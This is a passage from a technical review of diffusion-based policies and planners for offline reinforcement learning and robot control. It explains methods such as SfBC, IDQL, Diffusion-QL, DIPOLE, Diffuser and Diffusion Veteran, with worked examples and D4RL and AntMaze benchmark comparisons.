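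The experiment by He and colleagues covered one task with a small dataset, and they expect that policies trained on much more data may generalise properly. The dataset also had only one demonstration per position, so it contained no alternative routes that the copy could lose. Pan and colleagues tried a different lookup policy on Tool-Hang, which blends the actions of the five nearest recorded states, and it succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time. Replay may therefore describe simple grasping well but not precise assembly, although a lookup table with a learned code might have done better on Tool-Hang.

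### One good action or all of them

Pan and colleagues point out that a controller, unlike an image generator, does not need variety, because any action that leads to success will do. The humanoid trials partly support this. The standard policy always used the same arm to put the can in the bin and succeeded every time, while the balanced policy used both arms and succeeded in 90 per cent of trials. If the robot works under the same conditions as its demonstrations, learning a second way to do the task takes effort and may have no benefit.

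Zhang and colleagues reply that an obstacle, a new boundary or a different object may block the preferred route while the other stays open. A policy that no longer produces the open route will then fail, even though its training data contained that route. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since every route was open in all their experiments.

How much a faithful copy helps depends on what happens after sampling. Suppose a crate blocks the left route, and the policy has never seen a crate and ignores it. A policy that always goes left always fails, while a faithful copy of an even split fails half the time, which is better but still inadequate. A check could reject any chunk that would hit the crate and sample another. If the policy goes right in 35 per cent of samples, the average rate at which the matched Push-T policies took their less common direction, seven samples give a 95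 per cent chance of finding the open route. At 2.4 per cent, the average for the standard policies, the same chance requires more than 120 samples. Most of the standard policies would do even worse, because only two of the ten seeds contributed to that average.

Another option is to steer the sampling. *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) adds obstacle avoidance to an already trained diffusion policy while it generates each chunk of actions. Such guidance could be enough when the robot needs only a small detour. If the open route lies on the other side of the obstacle and the policy no longer generates it, guidance would have to push the sample through a region where the training data contain no actions.

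The case for copying the behaviour policy faithfully is strongest when something like a collision check or, in offline reinforcement learning, a learned critic then selects among the copy's samples.

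## Improving on the copied policy with a value function

A copy of a mediocre behaviour policy is still useful because it mostly produces actions that the data support. Suppose a beginner and an expert both contributed driving data. The copy drives like one or the other at random, but it rarely takes an action that neither driver tried, so a critic trained on the same data can estimate how well its actions work and rank the expert's higher.

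Methods differ in how they combine the copied policy with the critic. They may use the critic to select among finished samples, to add a term to the training loss or to steer the denoising steps. Some also train a separate policy that generates each action in a single step.

### The target policy

Let b(a | s) be the behaviour policy. The new policy π should have a high expected Q but stay close to b. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/b) over the new policy's actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when π takes an action that b never takes. In each state, the quantity to maximise is

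J(π) = E[Q(s, a)] − λ · KL(π ‖ b),

where the average is over actions from π, and the temperature λ sets the price of departing from the behaviour policy.

The solution has an exact formula. Define

π\*(a | s) = b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = λ log(π\*/b) + λ log Z(s), and substituting this into the objective gives

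J(π) = λ log Z(s) − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π\*. The target policy π\* is the behaviour policy with each probability multiplied by exp(Q/λ) and then rescaled.

Suppose that in one state the behaviour policy goes left 90 per cent of the time and right 10 per cent, with Q = 1 for left and Q = 2 for right. At λ = 1 the weights are 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 for left and 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for right, so the target policy goes right about 23 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.25 it goes right 86 per cent of the time, because a lower temperature gives the critic's Q-values more influence relative to the behaviour policy.

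An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its Q, but a learned copy can give that action a small probability. Suppose the copy gives a probability of 0.1 per cent to braking sharply, which nobody in the data did, and the critic wrongly estimates Q = 10 there. Even at λ = 1, the reweighted policy would brake sharply 87 per cent of the time. Leaving out an action that is in the data is also a serious error. If the copy loses the right-hand route, as many trained diffusion policies do, changing the temperature cannot restore it.

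### Choosing among samples

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) applied the formula directly in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*. Their method, Selecting from Behavior Candidates (SfBC), trains a diffusion model on the recorded actions with the ordinary denoising loss. In each state, it draws several candidate actions from the model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). The older approach, weighted regression, fits a Gaussian to the recorded actions after weighting each by exp(Q/λ), so it averages separate routes just as a cloned Gaussian does.

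A finite set of candidates only approximates the target. In the left–right example, ten candidates include at least one right turn with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, so keeping the best one gives a right turn about 65 per cent of the time. Picking one by weight at λ = 0.25 gives a right turn about 58 per cent of the time, well below the target's exact 86 per cent, because about a third of the sets contain no right turn.

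Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, combined the same kind of sampling with a critic from implicit Q-learning (IQL), an earlier method that never evaluates an untried action. IQL also learns V(s), an estimate of the value of the state as a whole, by minimising

L = E[ |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u² ], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

over recorded actions. The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the action is worse than V and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. A larger τ gives more weight to actions better than V, which pulls V up towards the best recorded actions. In the left–right example the average is 1.1, while τ = 0.9 gives V = 1.5. The critic then moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state.

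Hansen-Estruch and colleagues proved that V is the exact average value of a reweighted behaviour policy. In the example, the reweighted policy goes right half the time. The original IQL approximated its final policy with a Gaussian, which may be a poor fit. IDQL instead draws N actions from the diffusion copy and executes the one with the highest Q. This scored better than sampling in proportion to the weights, most likely because sampling sometimes picks a poor action.

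IDQL uses five denoising steps and samples 32 candidate actions on AntMaze or 128 on locomotion, so choosing each action takes 160 or 640 network evaluations. The candidates can be denoised in parallel, but the five steps must run in order. IDQL needs many candidates because good actions may be rare among the copied policy's samples.

Sampling more candidates helps only if the copied policy produces few stray actions. With a plain network, raising N lowered IDQL's scores, especially on AntMaze. A larger set is more likely to include an action that lies outside the data and that the critic overestimates, like the sharp braking above. A residual network with layer normalisation produced fewer outliers, and larger sets then improved the locomotion scores.

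### Adding the critic to the training loss

Selection can only return actions that the copy already generates. Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the diffusion model itself. Their method, Diffusion-QL, minimises

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(aᵏ, k, s)‖² − (η / E|Q|) · E[Q(s, a⁰)].

The first term is the cloning loss on recorded actions. In the second term, a⁰ is an action the current policy generates from noise, so lowering this term means generating actions with higher Q. Dividing by the average size of Q makes the weight η comparable across datasets.

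To compute the gradient of the second term, the algorithm backpropagates from Q(s, a⁰) through every denoising step to the starting noise, which requires storing each step's intermediate results. Critic updates also run the full denoising chain, because they need the policy's action in the next state. To limit this computation, Diffusion-QL uses only five denoising steps. On a toy problem with four clusters of actions, two steps left some samples in regions without data, while 50 kept the policy inside the clusters.

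Longer chains can also make the optimisation harder. *FLOWRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of steps in three online algorithms. The one that backpropagates through the chain got worse beyond five steps, whereas the two that avoid this improved with more steps.

The table gives average D4RL scores over nine locomotion and six AntMaze datasets. For the "one setting" columns, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues reran the methods and tuned a single hyperparameter for each group of tasks.

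| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Locomotion, one setting | AntMaze, one setting | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL (Gaussian policy) | 77.0 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 61.4 | 20 min |
| SfBC | 75.6 | 74.2 | Not rerun | Not rerun | 785 min |
| IDQL | 82.1 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 73.2 | 60 min |
| Diffusion-QL | 87.9 | 69.8 | 82.4 | 36.1 | 240 min |

Diffusion-QL performs best on locomotion tasks and IDQL on AntMaze. On Hopper's medium data, IDQL scored 65.4, no better than IQL, while Diffusion-QL scored 90.5. The half-trained agent that produced this data may rarely have taken the best action, but Diffusion-QL can follow the critic's gradient to a slightly better action nearby. Doing so is riskier in AntMaze, where the only reward comes at the goal and the critic's errors can spread over many steps. The published Diffusion-QL scores also relied on tuning for each task. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues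 acknowledge that testing with a single setting may not represent the other algorithms fairly, but per-task tuning is a drawback when a deployed agent can't try out several settings.

Diffusion-QL also averaged 69.0 on the kitchen tasks, compared with 53.3 for IQL and 38.4 for behaviour cloning.

Researchers have tried to avoid the long backward pass. Gao and colleagues describe EDP, which denoises a noisy action in one jump and evaluates Q at the result. This takes little compute but is biased, because the one-jump estimate is an average over possible clean actions, like the 0.40 in the earlier two-action example. BDPO instead gives each denoising step its own value function, so training only has to look one step ahead. In Gao and colleagues' tests on the locomotion datasets, BDPO averaged 95.2 and a rerun of Diffusion-QL averaged 85.9.

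### Guiding the denoising steps

Guidance leaves the copy unchanged and uses the critic only during sampling. The formula for the target policy implies that

∇ log π\*(a | s) = ∇ log b(a | s) + ∇Q(s, a)/λ,

so it is tempting to add the critic's gradient at every denoising step. But the formula holds only for clean actions, and the sampler spends most of its time on noisy ones.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived the correction. Exact guidance replaces Q with a value defined on noisy actions:

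Qᵏ(s, aᵏ) = λ log E[ exp(Q(s, a⁰)/λ) | aᵏ ].

The average is over the clean actions a⁰ that could have led to aᵏ, weighted by how likely each one is under the behaviour policy.

In the left–right example, let left be −1 and right +1, and suppose the noisy value is 0.3 at a signal level of 0.5. Right is rare in the data, so the probability that this value came from +1 is only 21 per cent. At λ = 0.25 the exact noisy value is 1.62, and it increases as the noisy action moves right. The ordinary critic has no data at 0.3 because nobody took that action, and it has none at the denoised guess, −0.59, either. Near pure noise, the exact value is almost constant because the noisy action contains almost no information about the clean one. The exact guidance therefore approaches zero, while the ordinary critic might still have a steep and meaningless gradient.

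The average inside the logarithm is hard to compute, so Lu and colleagues train a second network, f, by comparison. For one state, the procedure takes several clean actions aᵢ from the behaviour distribution, adds noise to each, and minimises

L = −E Σᵢ wᵢ log [ exp f(aᵢᵏ) / Σⱼ exp f(aⱼᵏ) ], with wᵢ = exp(Q(aᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(Q(aⱼ)/λ).

The weights wᵢ rank the clean actions, and f has to reproduce that ranking from their noisy versions. The denominator of wᵢ makes training more stable but introduces a bias, which shrinks as the number of actions grows. Without the denominator, the gradient of f would be exactly the one required for guidance, given unlimited data and network capacity.

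A 2026 alternative avoids the second network. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a noisy action as the plain average of Q over the clean actions it may lead to under the current policy. They show that its gradient is

∇Q_noisy = E[ (Q(s, a) − Q_noisy) · ∇ log q(aᵏ | a) ],

where q is the noising process. Each clean action pulls the noisy one towards itself if its Q is above average and pushes it away if its Q is below. In the example, Q_noisy is 1.21. Right has an advantage of 0.79 and pulls, while left has −0.21 and pushes, so both move the sample to the right. The calculation needs the critic only at clean actions and does not backpropagate through the denoising chain. Selim and colleagues turn the gradient into a regression loss for the policy and report consistent gains over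 earlier methods on D4RL and on image-based OGBench tasks.

The plain average of 1.21 differs from the exact value of 1.62 because the formula Lu and colleagues derived gives extra weight to the best outcomes at low temperatures. Under the same policy, the two agree only when λ is large.

On the locomotion datasets that Gao and colleagues tabulate, the exact method based on contrastive energy prediction averages 86.6, while DAC, which uses the approximation of applying the ordinary critic's gradient to noisy actions, averages 93.9. The methods also differ in their critics and tuning, so this doesn't show that the approximation is harmless. It does suggest that other design choices matter more than exactness on these tasks.

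### Policies that act in one step

Instead of speeding up the sampler, a method can use the diffusion model only during training. Chen, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Diffusion Policies Creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a diffusion copy alongside a one-step policy that makes the decisions. The one-step policy minimises

L = c · E[ w(k) ‖â(aᵏ, k, s) − a‖² ] − E[Q(s, a)].

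Here, a is an action from the one-step policy, aᵏ is the same action with noise added, and â is the diffusion model's estimate of the clean action. The factor w(k) weights the noise levels, and c sets the strength of the constraint.

The squared term measures how well the diffusion model restores the action after noise is added to it. Suppose the data contain −1 and +1 equally often and the one-step policy outputs 0. At a signal level of 0.95, the noise usually leads the denoiser to predict something close to one of the recorded actions, and the average penalty is about 0.8. If the policy outputs −1 or +1 instead, the denoiser restores that action almost exactly and the penalty is close to zero. Because the penalty is about the same for both recorded actions, the critic's value estimates can determine which one the policy outputs.

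This method, called DTQL, uses an IQL critic and needs no denoising steps when the agent acts. Chen and colleagues report that it outperformed other methods on most D4RL tasks, and that the penalty worked better than distillation based on KL divergence. The one-step policy can be a Gaussian, though it then needs an extra likelihood term to keep exploring during training. The diffusion model only identifies which actions the data supports, and the policy that chooses among them can have a single peak.

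Consistency policies also reduce the number of denoising steps. A consistency model learns to map an action at any noise level directly to the end of its denoising path, and it is trained so that its predictions from different points on the same path agree. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses these models for behaviour cloning and in an offline actor-critic algorithm.

Dong, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Mean Flow Policy Optimization*, pursue the same aim in online reinforcement learning, where they say most diffusion methods need 10 to 20 sampling steps. Their network predicts the average velocity over an interval instead of the velocity at the start of the interval. This addresses the problem in the earlier flow-matching example, where one full-length step from noise landed on 0.

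How fast a policy runs also depends on its implementation. On HalfCheetah, Gao and colleagues measured 2,623 actions per second for a Gaussian policy and between 728 and 1,397 for five diffusion policies, all with compiled code. One of the diffusion policies produced 92 actions per second in its original implementation and 1,397 in theirs, a larger difference than the one between the Gaussian and diffusion policies.

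### Weighting the recorded actions

The taxonomy by Gao and colleagues sorts methods by how the critic guides the policy and by which policy they stay close to. Offline methods stay close to the behaviour policy. Online methods may stay close to the previous version of the policy or to a uniform distribution, which encourages exploration. The categories of critic guidance include selection, gradients through the sampler, guided denoising, policy-gradient methods and weighted matching. The policy-gradient methods in their table all stay close to the previous policy. Weighted matching multiplies the denoising loss for each recorded action by exp(Q/λ).

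In theory, weighted matching leads exactly to the target policy. However, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that it did not improve IDQL, and they point to evidence that highly expressive models fit every training example regardless of its weight. Weights make a difference only where fitting one example better means fitting another worse. If a state appears only once in the dataset, with one action, doubling that example's weight doubles its loss but leaves the best prediction unchanged.

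Exponential weights can also destabilise training. At λ = 0.25, an advantage of 1 in Q multiplies an action's weight by about 55, and an advantage of 3 by more than 160,000, so a few examples dominate each batch. Clipping the weights or raising λ prevents this but makes the policy less selective.

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization*, address the instability with a pair of policies. Their method, DIPOLE, computes each recorded action's advantage A, which is Q minus V, and passes it through a sigmoid function σ that stays between 0 and 1. One diffusion model trains with weights σ(A/λ) and favours good actions. The other trains with weights 1 − σ(A/λ) and favours bad ones. The sampler combines their noise predictions:

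combined noise = (1 + w) · ε̂⁺ − w · ε̂⁻.

The corresponding target is b · σ(A/λ) · exp(wA/λ), up to rescaling. In the left–right example with λ = 1, the positive policy alone goes right 14 per cent of the time. With w = 4, the target goes right 90 per cent of the time, although no training weight exceeded 1. The user can change w after training.

The formula is exact for clean actions, but the sampler combines predictions for noisy actions. By Lu and colleagues' argument, the result only approximates the target, and a large w carries the same risk as strong classifier-free guidance.

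DIPOLE scored 44 per cent on a set of OGBench tasks with two cubes, where IDQL scored 15 and flow Q-learning 29. On the largest humanoid maze it scored 6, while a method that selects among samples from a flow model scored 11. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned a driving model with a billion parameters and tested it on the NAVSIM benchmark. Fine-tuning on the training scenes raised its score from 88.3 to 89.7. Fine-tuning on the test scenes instead, without their recorded human trajectories, raised it to 94.8, but this result measures adaptation to known scenes.

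### Correcting the critic

All these methods depend on the critic's accuracy. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep a diffusion policy similar to Diffusion-QL's but change the critic's update. They first estimate Q_b, the value of following the behaviour policy, and then use the target

r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)] + c · (Q_b(s, a) − Q(s, a)).

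The extra term moves Q towards Q_b, which counters both overestimation and the excessive pessimism of critics that penalise every unfamiliar action.

Pulling the learned value towards the behaviour policy's value, Q_b, underestimates a policy that is better than the behaviour policy. Suppose the true difference in value between the two policies is the same everywhere. At the update's fixed point, the learned value then lies a fraction c / (1 − γ + c) of the way from the true value back to Q_b. With γ = 0.99, even c = 0.01 halves the estimated improvement. A uniform shift would not change which action looks best, but uneven shifts could. Dong and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error that grows with the distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy.

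### How much comes from the policy and how much from the critic

Wang and colleagues varied the two components separately on the three medium-expert locomotion datasets. They compared diffusion with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), an older generative model that Fujimoto and colleagues had used to model the recorded actions.

| Use of the critic | CVAE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| None (cloning) | 79.9 | 85.9 |
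| Selects and slightly adjusts samples | 105.1 | 106.0 |
| Adds a term to the training loss | 76.6 | 106.9 |

When the critic selects among samples, it adds at least 20 points with either model, while diffusion adds less than one. Diffusion's advantage grows to 30 points when the critic's gradient trains the policy directly. About two thirds of that gap comes from Walker2d, where the CVAE version averaged 50.5 and varied widely between runs. On these datasets, the expressive policy helped mainly by keeping the critic's gradient under control.

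Results are similar on the harder AntMaze tasks. On the four medium and large datasets, behaviour cloning scored 0. TD3+BC, which trains a simple policy with both a critic and a cloning term, averaged about 3, so having a critic was not enough. IQL reached 57 with a Gaussian policy, and IDQL reached about 75 with the same kind of critic. IQL's gain over TD3+BC was much larger than IDQL's gain over IQL, and it did not require an expressive policy. IDQL's 18-point gain can't all be attributed to diffusion, because IDQL also introduced selection among many samples.

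On nine tasks from ExORL, a suite whose data come from an exploration algorithm, DIPOLE's average return was 527 when it selected among samples at test time and 408 when it did not. IQL averaged 326, and a plain flow copy whose samples were ranked by an IQL-style critic averaged 506. Most of DIPOLE's lead over IQL was therefore available without improving the generative model.

Network design is also a confounder. In online tests by Gao and colleagues, a more modern network substantially improved the diffusion methods on difficult tasks. Among their Gaussian baselines, soft actor-critic was competitive on most locomotion tasks, and proximal policy optimisation gave the best and most stable results on four robot simulations. Online agents collect their own data and don't have to copy a mixed behaviour policy, so they benefit less from an expressive policy.

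*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) measured how performance changes with the amount of data under different algorithmic choices. It found that the main limits were often how the algorithm turns the critic into a policy and how well that policy generalises to the states it encounters at test time. Researchers had usually blamed inaccurate critics instead. The paper recommends using the critic's gradient, as Diffusion-QL does, rather than weighted regression. This fits the locomotion results, though selection did better and needed less tuning on AntMaze.

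Generalisation is a harder problem for these methods to address. The diffusion model learns which actions are typical in the recorded states, and the critic ranks those actions. If the agent reaches a state the data doesn't cover, both models have to extrapolate, and modelling the recorded actions more accurately may not help. The study suggests collecting data with wider coverage where possible, or using the value function to keep training the policy at test time.

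## Generating a whole trajectory and acting on it

A critic reduces everything that may follow an action to a single number. A diffusion planner instead generates the future states, then finds an action that leads towards the first of them. An engineer can inspect this plan, for example to check whether it goes through a wall, and can often change the goal without retraining the model. But the plan may contain states that the agent can't reach, or can reach only with luck.

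### A plan as one array

The planner stores a plan as an array with one column per time step and denoises all the columns together. If the plan includes actions, the array is

x = [ s₀ s₁ … s_H ; a₀ a₁ … a_H ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows and H is the planning horizon. Some planners leave out the second row and generate only states. A ball in a maze has two coordinates and two velocities, and two forces push it, so each column contains six numbers and a plan of 100 columns contains 600. Training cuts windows of this length from the recorded trajectories and applies the usual denoising loss to the whole array.

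Denoising the columns together lets the end of a plan influence its beginning. Suppose each recorded position differs from the previous one by an independent random step with mean zero and the same variance. Starting from position 0, the best prediction of the next position is 0. If the plan must also reach position 2 on the second step, the best estimate of the position in between is 1. A model that generates states in time order would have to fix that middle position before the goal could affect it.

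### Diffuser

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced Diffuser, to their knowledge the first use of diffusion models in reinforcement learning. The usual model-based approach trains a model to predict one time step and passes it to a separate optimiser, which searches for good action sequences. The optimiser often finds sequences that exploit the model's errors. Diffuser replaces this search with sampling from a distribution proportional to

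p(x) · h(x),

where p(x) is the learned distribution of trajectories and h(x) describes the task. Only h depends on the task, so one trained model can serve several tasks.

The network applies convolutions along the time axis, so a single denoising step adjusts each column to fit its neighbours. Over many steps, these local adjustments spread through the whole plan, which allows some stitching together of parts of different training trajectories. After training on only straight trajectories, Diffuser generated V-shaped ones that switched from one line to another where they crossed. The size of the initial noise array sets the length of the plan, so the user can change the length after training.

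For a goal-reaching task, Diffuser treats planning like *inpainting*, in which an image model fills in the missing part of a picture. The sampler overwrites s₀ with the current state and s_H with the goal after every denoising step, and the network fills in a route between them. For a task with rewards, h(x) is the exponential of the total reward, and a separate network J learns to predict a trajectory's return from a noisy version of it. The agent then repeats this loop:

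1. Observe the current state s and fill the array with Gaussian noise.
2. At each denoising step, apply classifier guidance, which shifts the mean μ of the next, cleaner array to μ + wΣ∇J(μ), and sample around the shifted mean.
3. Overwrite the first state in the array with s.
4. After the last denoising step, execute the first action, discard the rest of the plan and start again from the new state.

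In Maze2D, Diffuser averaged 119.5 by following a single inpainted plan without replanning, while IQL averaged 47.0. MPPI, a classical planner that samples many action sequences, scored 16.2 even with the true dynamics, so accurate prediction was not enough to solve these mazes. Janner and colleagues then moved the goal at random in each episode. Diffuser needed no retraining and averaged 129.4, while a version of IQL trained for many goals averaged 16.9.

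The same flexibility helped with stacking blocks. One trained model averaged 54.4 out of 100 across three tasks: building a tower, building it in a given order and matching a reference arrangement. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that penalises unfamiliar actions, averaged 8.1. On the locomotion tasks, which have one fixed objective, Diffuser averaged 77.5 and CQL 77.6. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a predictor inside MPPI, it did no better than random actions. They attribute its success to the combination of modelling and planning, not to more accurate predictions.

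### Decision Diffuser

Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, removed the actions from the array. Joint torques change abruptly from one time step to the next and are harder to model than the smoother states, and in some tasks the actions are discrete. Their method, Decision Diffuser, generates only states and recovers the action with an *inverse dynamics model*,

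aₜ = f(sₜ, sₜ₊₁),

which learns from the same recorded transitions which action led from one state to the next.

Decision Diffuser also needs no separate return predictor. During training, the diffusion model receives each trajectory's return, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as a label. When the agent acts, the sampler conditions on a return of 1, using classifier-free guidance. It also adds less fresh noise than usual at each denoising step, which favours more probable trajectories. The inverse dynamics model then computes an action from the current state and the next planned state, and the agent executes that action and plans again.

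Ajay and colleagues tested these choices on the three Hopper datasets. Decision Diffuser averaged 97.0, compared with 84.7 for a version that kept the actions in the array and 75.4 for one that used the requested return to generate only the current action. Generating future states therefore helped even though the agent executed only one action. The advantage over Diffuser is less certain. On Hopper's medium data, Ajay and colleagues report 79.3 for Decision Diffuser and 58.5 for Diffuser, but Janner and colleagues report 74.3 for Diffuser on the same data, which removes most of the gap.

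The label can also be a constraint or a skill, and the sampler can combine several labels by adding their guidance terms:

guided noise = ε̂(xᵏ, ∅, k) + w Σᵢ [ε̂(xᵏ, yᵢ, k) − ε̂(xᵏ, ∅, k)].

In theory this requires the labels to be independent of each other once the trajectory is known. Ajay and colleagues trained the model on demonstrations that each satisfied one constraint, such as "block 1 is higher than block 2". In 63.8 per cent of trials, the model satisfied combinations of constraints that appeared in no demonstration, about as often as it satisfied single constraints. A model trained on separate running gaits of a four-legged robot produced runs that split about 60 to 40 between bounding and pacing when sampling was conditioned on both gaits.

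### Which design choices matter

Both planners scored poorly on the four medium and large AntMaze datasets, where Diffuser averaged 13.3 and Decision Diffuser 3.0. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which parts of the design were responsible. They first searched for the best overall configuration, then changed one component at a time.

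The result is a planner called Diffusion Veteran. It generates 50 sequences of states starting from the current state, without guidance. A critic trained to predict the return of recorded sequences picks the one with the highest predicted return, and an inverse dynamics model turns its first transition into an action. Diffusion Veteran averaged 83.2 on AntMaze.

Leaving actions out of the plan helped most where control was difficult. When plans covered every time step, the version that generated only states averaged 77.5 on the kitchen tasks and 57.8 on AntMaze, compared with 52.3 and 44.2 for the version that generated states and actions together. In Maze2D, where the agent only has to push a ball, the joint version scored slightly higher, with 151.1 compared with 142.4.

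The *stride* is the number of environment time steps between neighbouring columns. Most earlier planners used a stride of 1. On AntMaze, Diffusion Veteran uses 40 columns with a stride of 25, so its plan reaches 975 time steps ahead. At this stride, the inverse dynamics model learns which action began each recorded 25-step segment. Raising the stride from 1 to 25 increased the AntMaze average from 57.8 to 83.2, but a stride of 5 reduced it to 29.6, so the stride needs tuning. Hierarchical planners, such as the one in *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024), also rely on planning at a coarser timescale.

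Diffusion Veteran also replaces the convolutional U-Net with a transformer, whose attention can connect distant columns directly. The transformer did better on eight of the nine maze and kitchen datasets, but the size of its advantage depends on the task and the rest of the design. On AntMaze with a stride of 15, the U-Net averaged 81.1 and the transformer 79.4. On the kitchen tasks, the U-Net never averaged more than 32.0, although Diffuser had reached 54.1 there with a U-Net. Adding layers to the transformer did not always help. On the Adroit hand tasks, it averaged 23.3 with one layer, 69.5 with two and 68.1 with three.

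Lu and colleagues also compared ways of favouring plans with a high return. The table gives each method's best average over the strides they tested.

| How the planner favours high return | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates 50 plans without guidance and keeps the one the critic rates highest | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 88.6 | 57.1 | 93.5 |
| Classifier guidance | 62.3 | 71.3 | 127.3 |
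| Neither guidance nor selection | 64.5 | 68.3 | 58.8 |

Selection worked best in both kinds of maze, although the common practice is to guide the sampler. Classifier-free guidance worked best in the kitchen, where most of the recorded trajectories are far from optimal. Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works well when the data contain many near-optimal trajectories, because a good plan is then likely to appear among the 50 samples. Classifier-free guidance also requires the user to fix a target return, even though the return still available changes as the task proceeds. On AntMaze, the planner scored 68.3 without the critic, compared with 57.1 for IQL.

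### Planners against policies

The next table compares planners with policies that generate only the current action. The AntMaze averages cover the four medium and large datasets, and the kitchen averages cover the "mixed" and "partial" ones.

| Method | AntMaze | Maze2D | Kitchen | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser (planner) | 13.3 | 119.5 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| Decision Diffuser (planner) | 3.0 | Not reported | 65.8 | 81.8 |
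| Diffusion Veteran (planner) | 83.2 | 163.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| IDQL (policy) | 75.2 | 79.2 | 66.6 | 82.1 |
| Diffusion-QL (policy), original | 64.6 | Not reported | 61.6 | 87.9 |
| Diffusion-QL (policy), later replication | 80.5 | 159.8 | 60.3 | 89.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that planners are better at mazes and kitchen tasks, and policies at locomotion. They argue that a distant goal with little reward along the way calls for looking ahead, whereas a running robot receives reward at every step. The kitchen and locomotion results support this, but the maze results do so only weakly, because the replicated Diffusion-QL came within three points of the planner on AntMaze and four on Maze2D. On the Adroit hand tasks, the best policy (IDQL, 71.0) and the best planner (Decision Diffuser, 71.2) were nearly level.

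### Mistaking luck for a good decision

Suppose an agent makes a single decision. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. A risky action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 0.5. If the behaviour policy chose each action half the time, half the recorded returns are 0.6, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0.

Every record with a return of 1 contains the risky action, so a model that has learned these data perfectly chooses the risky action every time it is asked for a return of 1. Its average return is then 0.5, which is lower than both the safe action's return and the behaviour policy's average of 0.55.

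The model makes no error about the data. By Bayes' rule,

p(a | R) ∝ p(a) · p(R | a),

so conditioning on a return R favours actions that could have produced R, whatever else they might produce. The return depends on the agent's choice and on luck, but the agent controls only the choice. Asking for 0.6 would select the safe action, but the user would need to know in advance what the best policy can achieve on average, and in a longer task that figure changes from state to state.

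Reward guidance has the same flaw when it weights whole trajectories. With weights exp(R/λ) and a temperature λ of 0.1, winning trajectories get most of the weight, and the risky action receives 96 per cent of the probability. Weighting actions by exp(Q/λ) instead gives the risky action 27 per cent, because Q averages over wins and losses before the exponential magnifies the differences.

Selecting among sampled plans doesn't help either if the plans include the outcome. Each plan has a one-in-four chance of showing a win, so a set of 50 almost certainly includes a win. The critic correctly rates that future as the best, and the inverse dynamics model returns the risky action, since only that action could lead to it. An and Zhou (2026) point out in *DPDP* that a high-return sample describes only one possible continuation, so its return does not estimate the expected value of its first action.

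The standard benchmarks rarely reveal this problem. In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same state always produce the same return, so a high return is evidence of good actions. Ajay and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests used deterministic or nearly deterministic environments. In practice, information missing from the recorded state can have the same effect as randomness. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend may receive a high return only because the road happened to be empty.

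*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) keeps the conditioning but changes the label. The method sorts trajectories into groups that carry as little information as possible about the environment's random outcomes, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the gamble, there would be one group for each action, labelled 0.6 for the safe action and 0.5 for the risky one, so asking for the highest label would select the safe action. If the sorting put the wins in a group of their own, asking for the highest label would select the risky action again.

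Another remedy is a critic Q(s, a), because its training target averages over the next states that followed an action. An action-conditioned model of the environment can also be used to simulate several futures for each action and average their returns. Both remedies rely on learned estimates that may be wrong outside the data, and Decision Diffuser was meant to avoid such estimates.

### Plans that cannot happen

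A plan may also contain a transition that no action can produce, such as a step through a wall. Choosing the plan that the critic scores highest makes this more likely to matter, because a route through a wall is short and may score highly. Drawing more samples gives the planner more good plans to choose from, but can also make it more likely to select an impossible one. Suppose that one plan in 100 crosses a wall and that such plans always score highest. The planner then selects a wall-crossing plan 39 per cent of the time when it draws 50 samples, and 99 per cent of the time when it draws 500.

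*Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a plan is feasible from how valuable it is. Its method, SAGE, leaves the planner and its critic unchanged and adds two networks, both trained on the recorded trajectories without rewards. The first, an encoder, turns each state into a vector z. It learns by predicting the vectors of later states from a partly masked window of earlier states. The second network, f, predicts the next vector from the current vector and the action. An extra loss term penalises f if it still predicts accurately when given the wrong actions, which forces it to take the actions into account.

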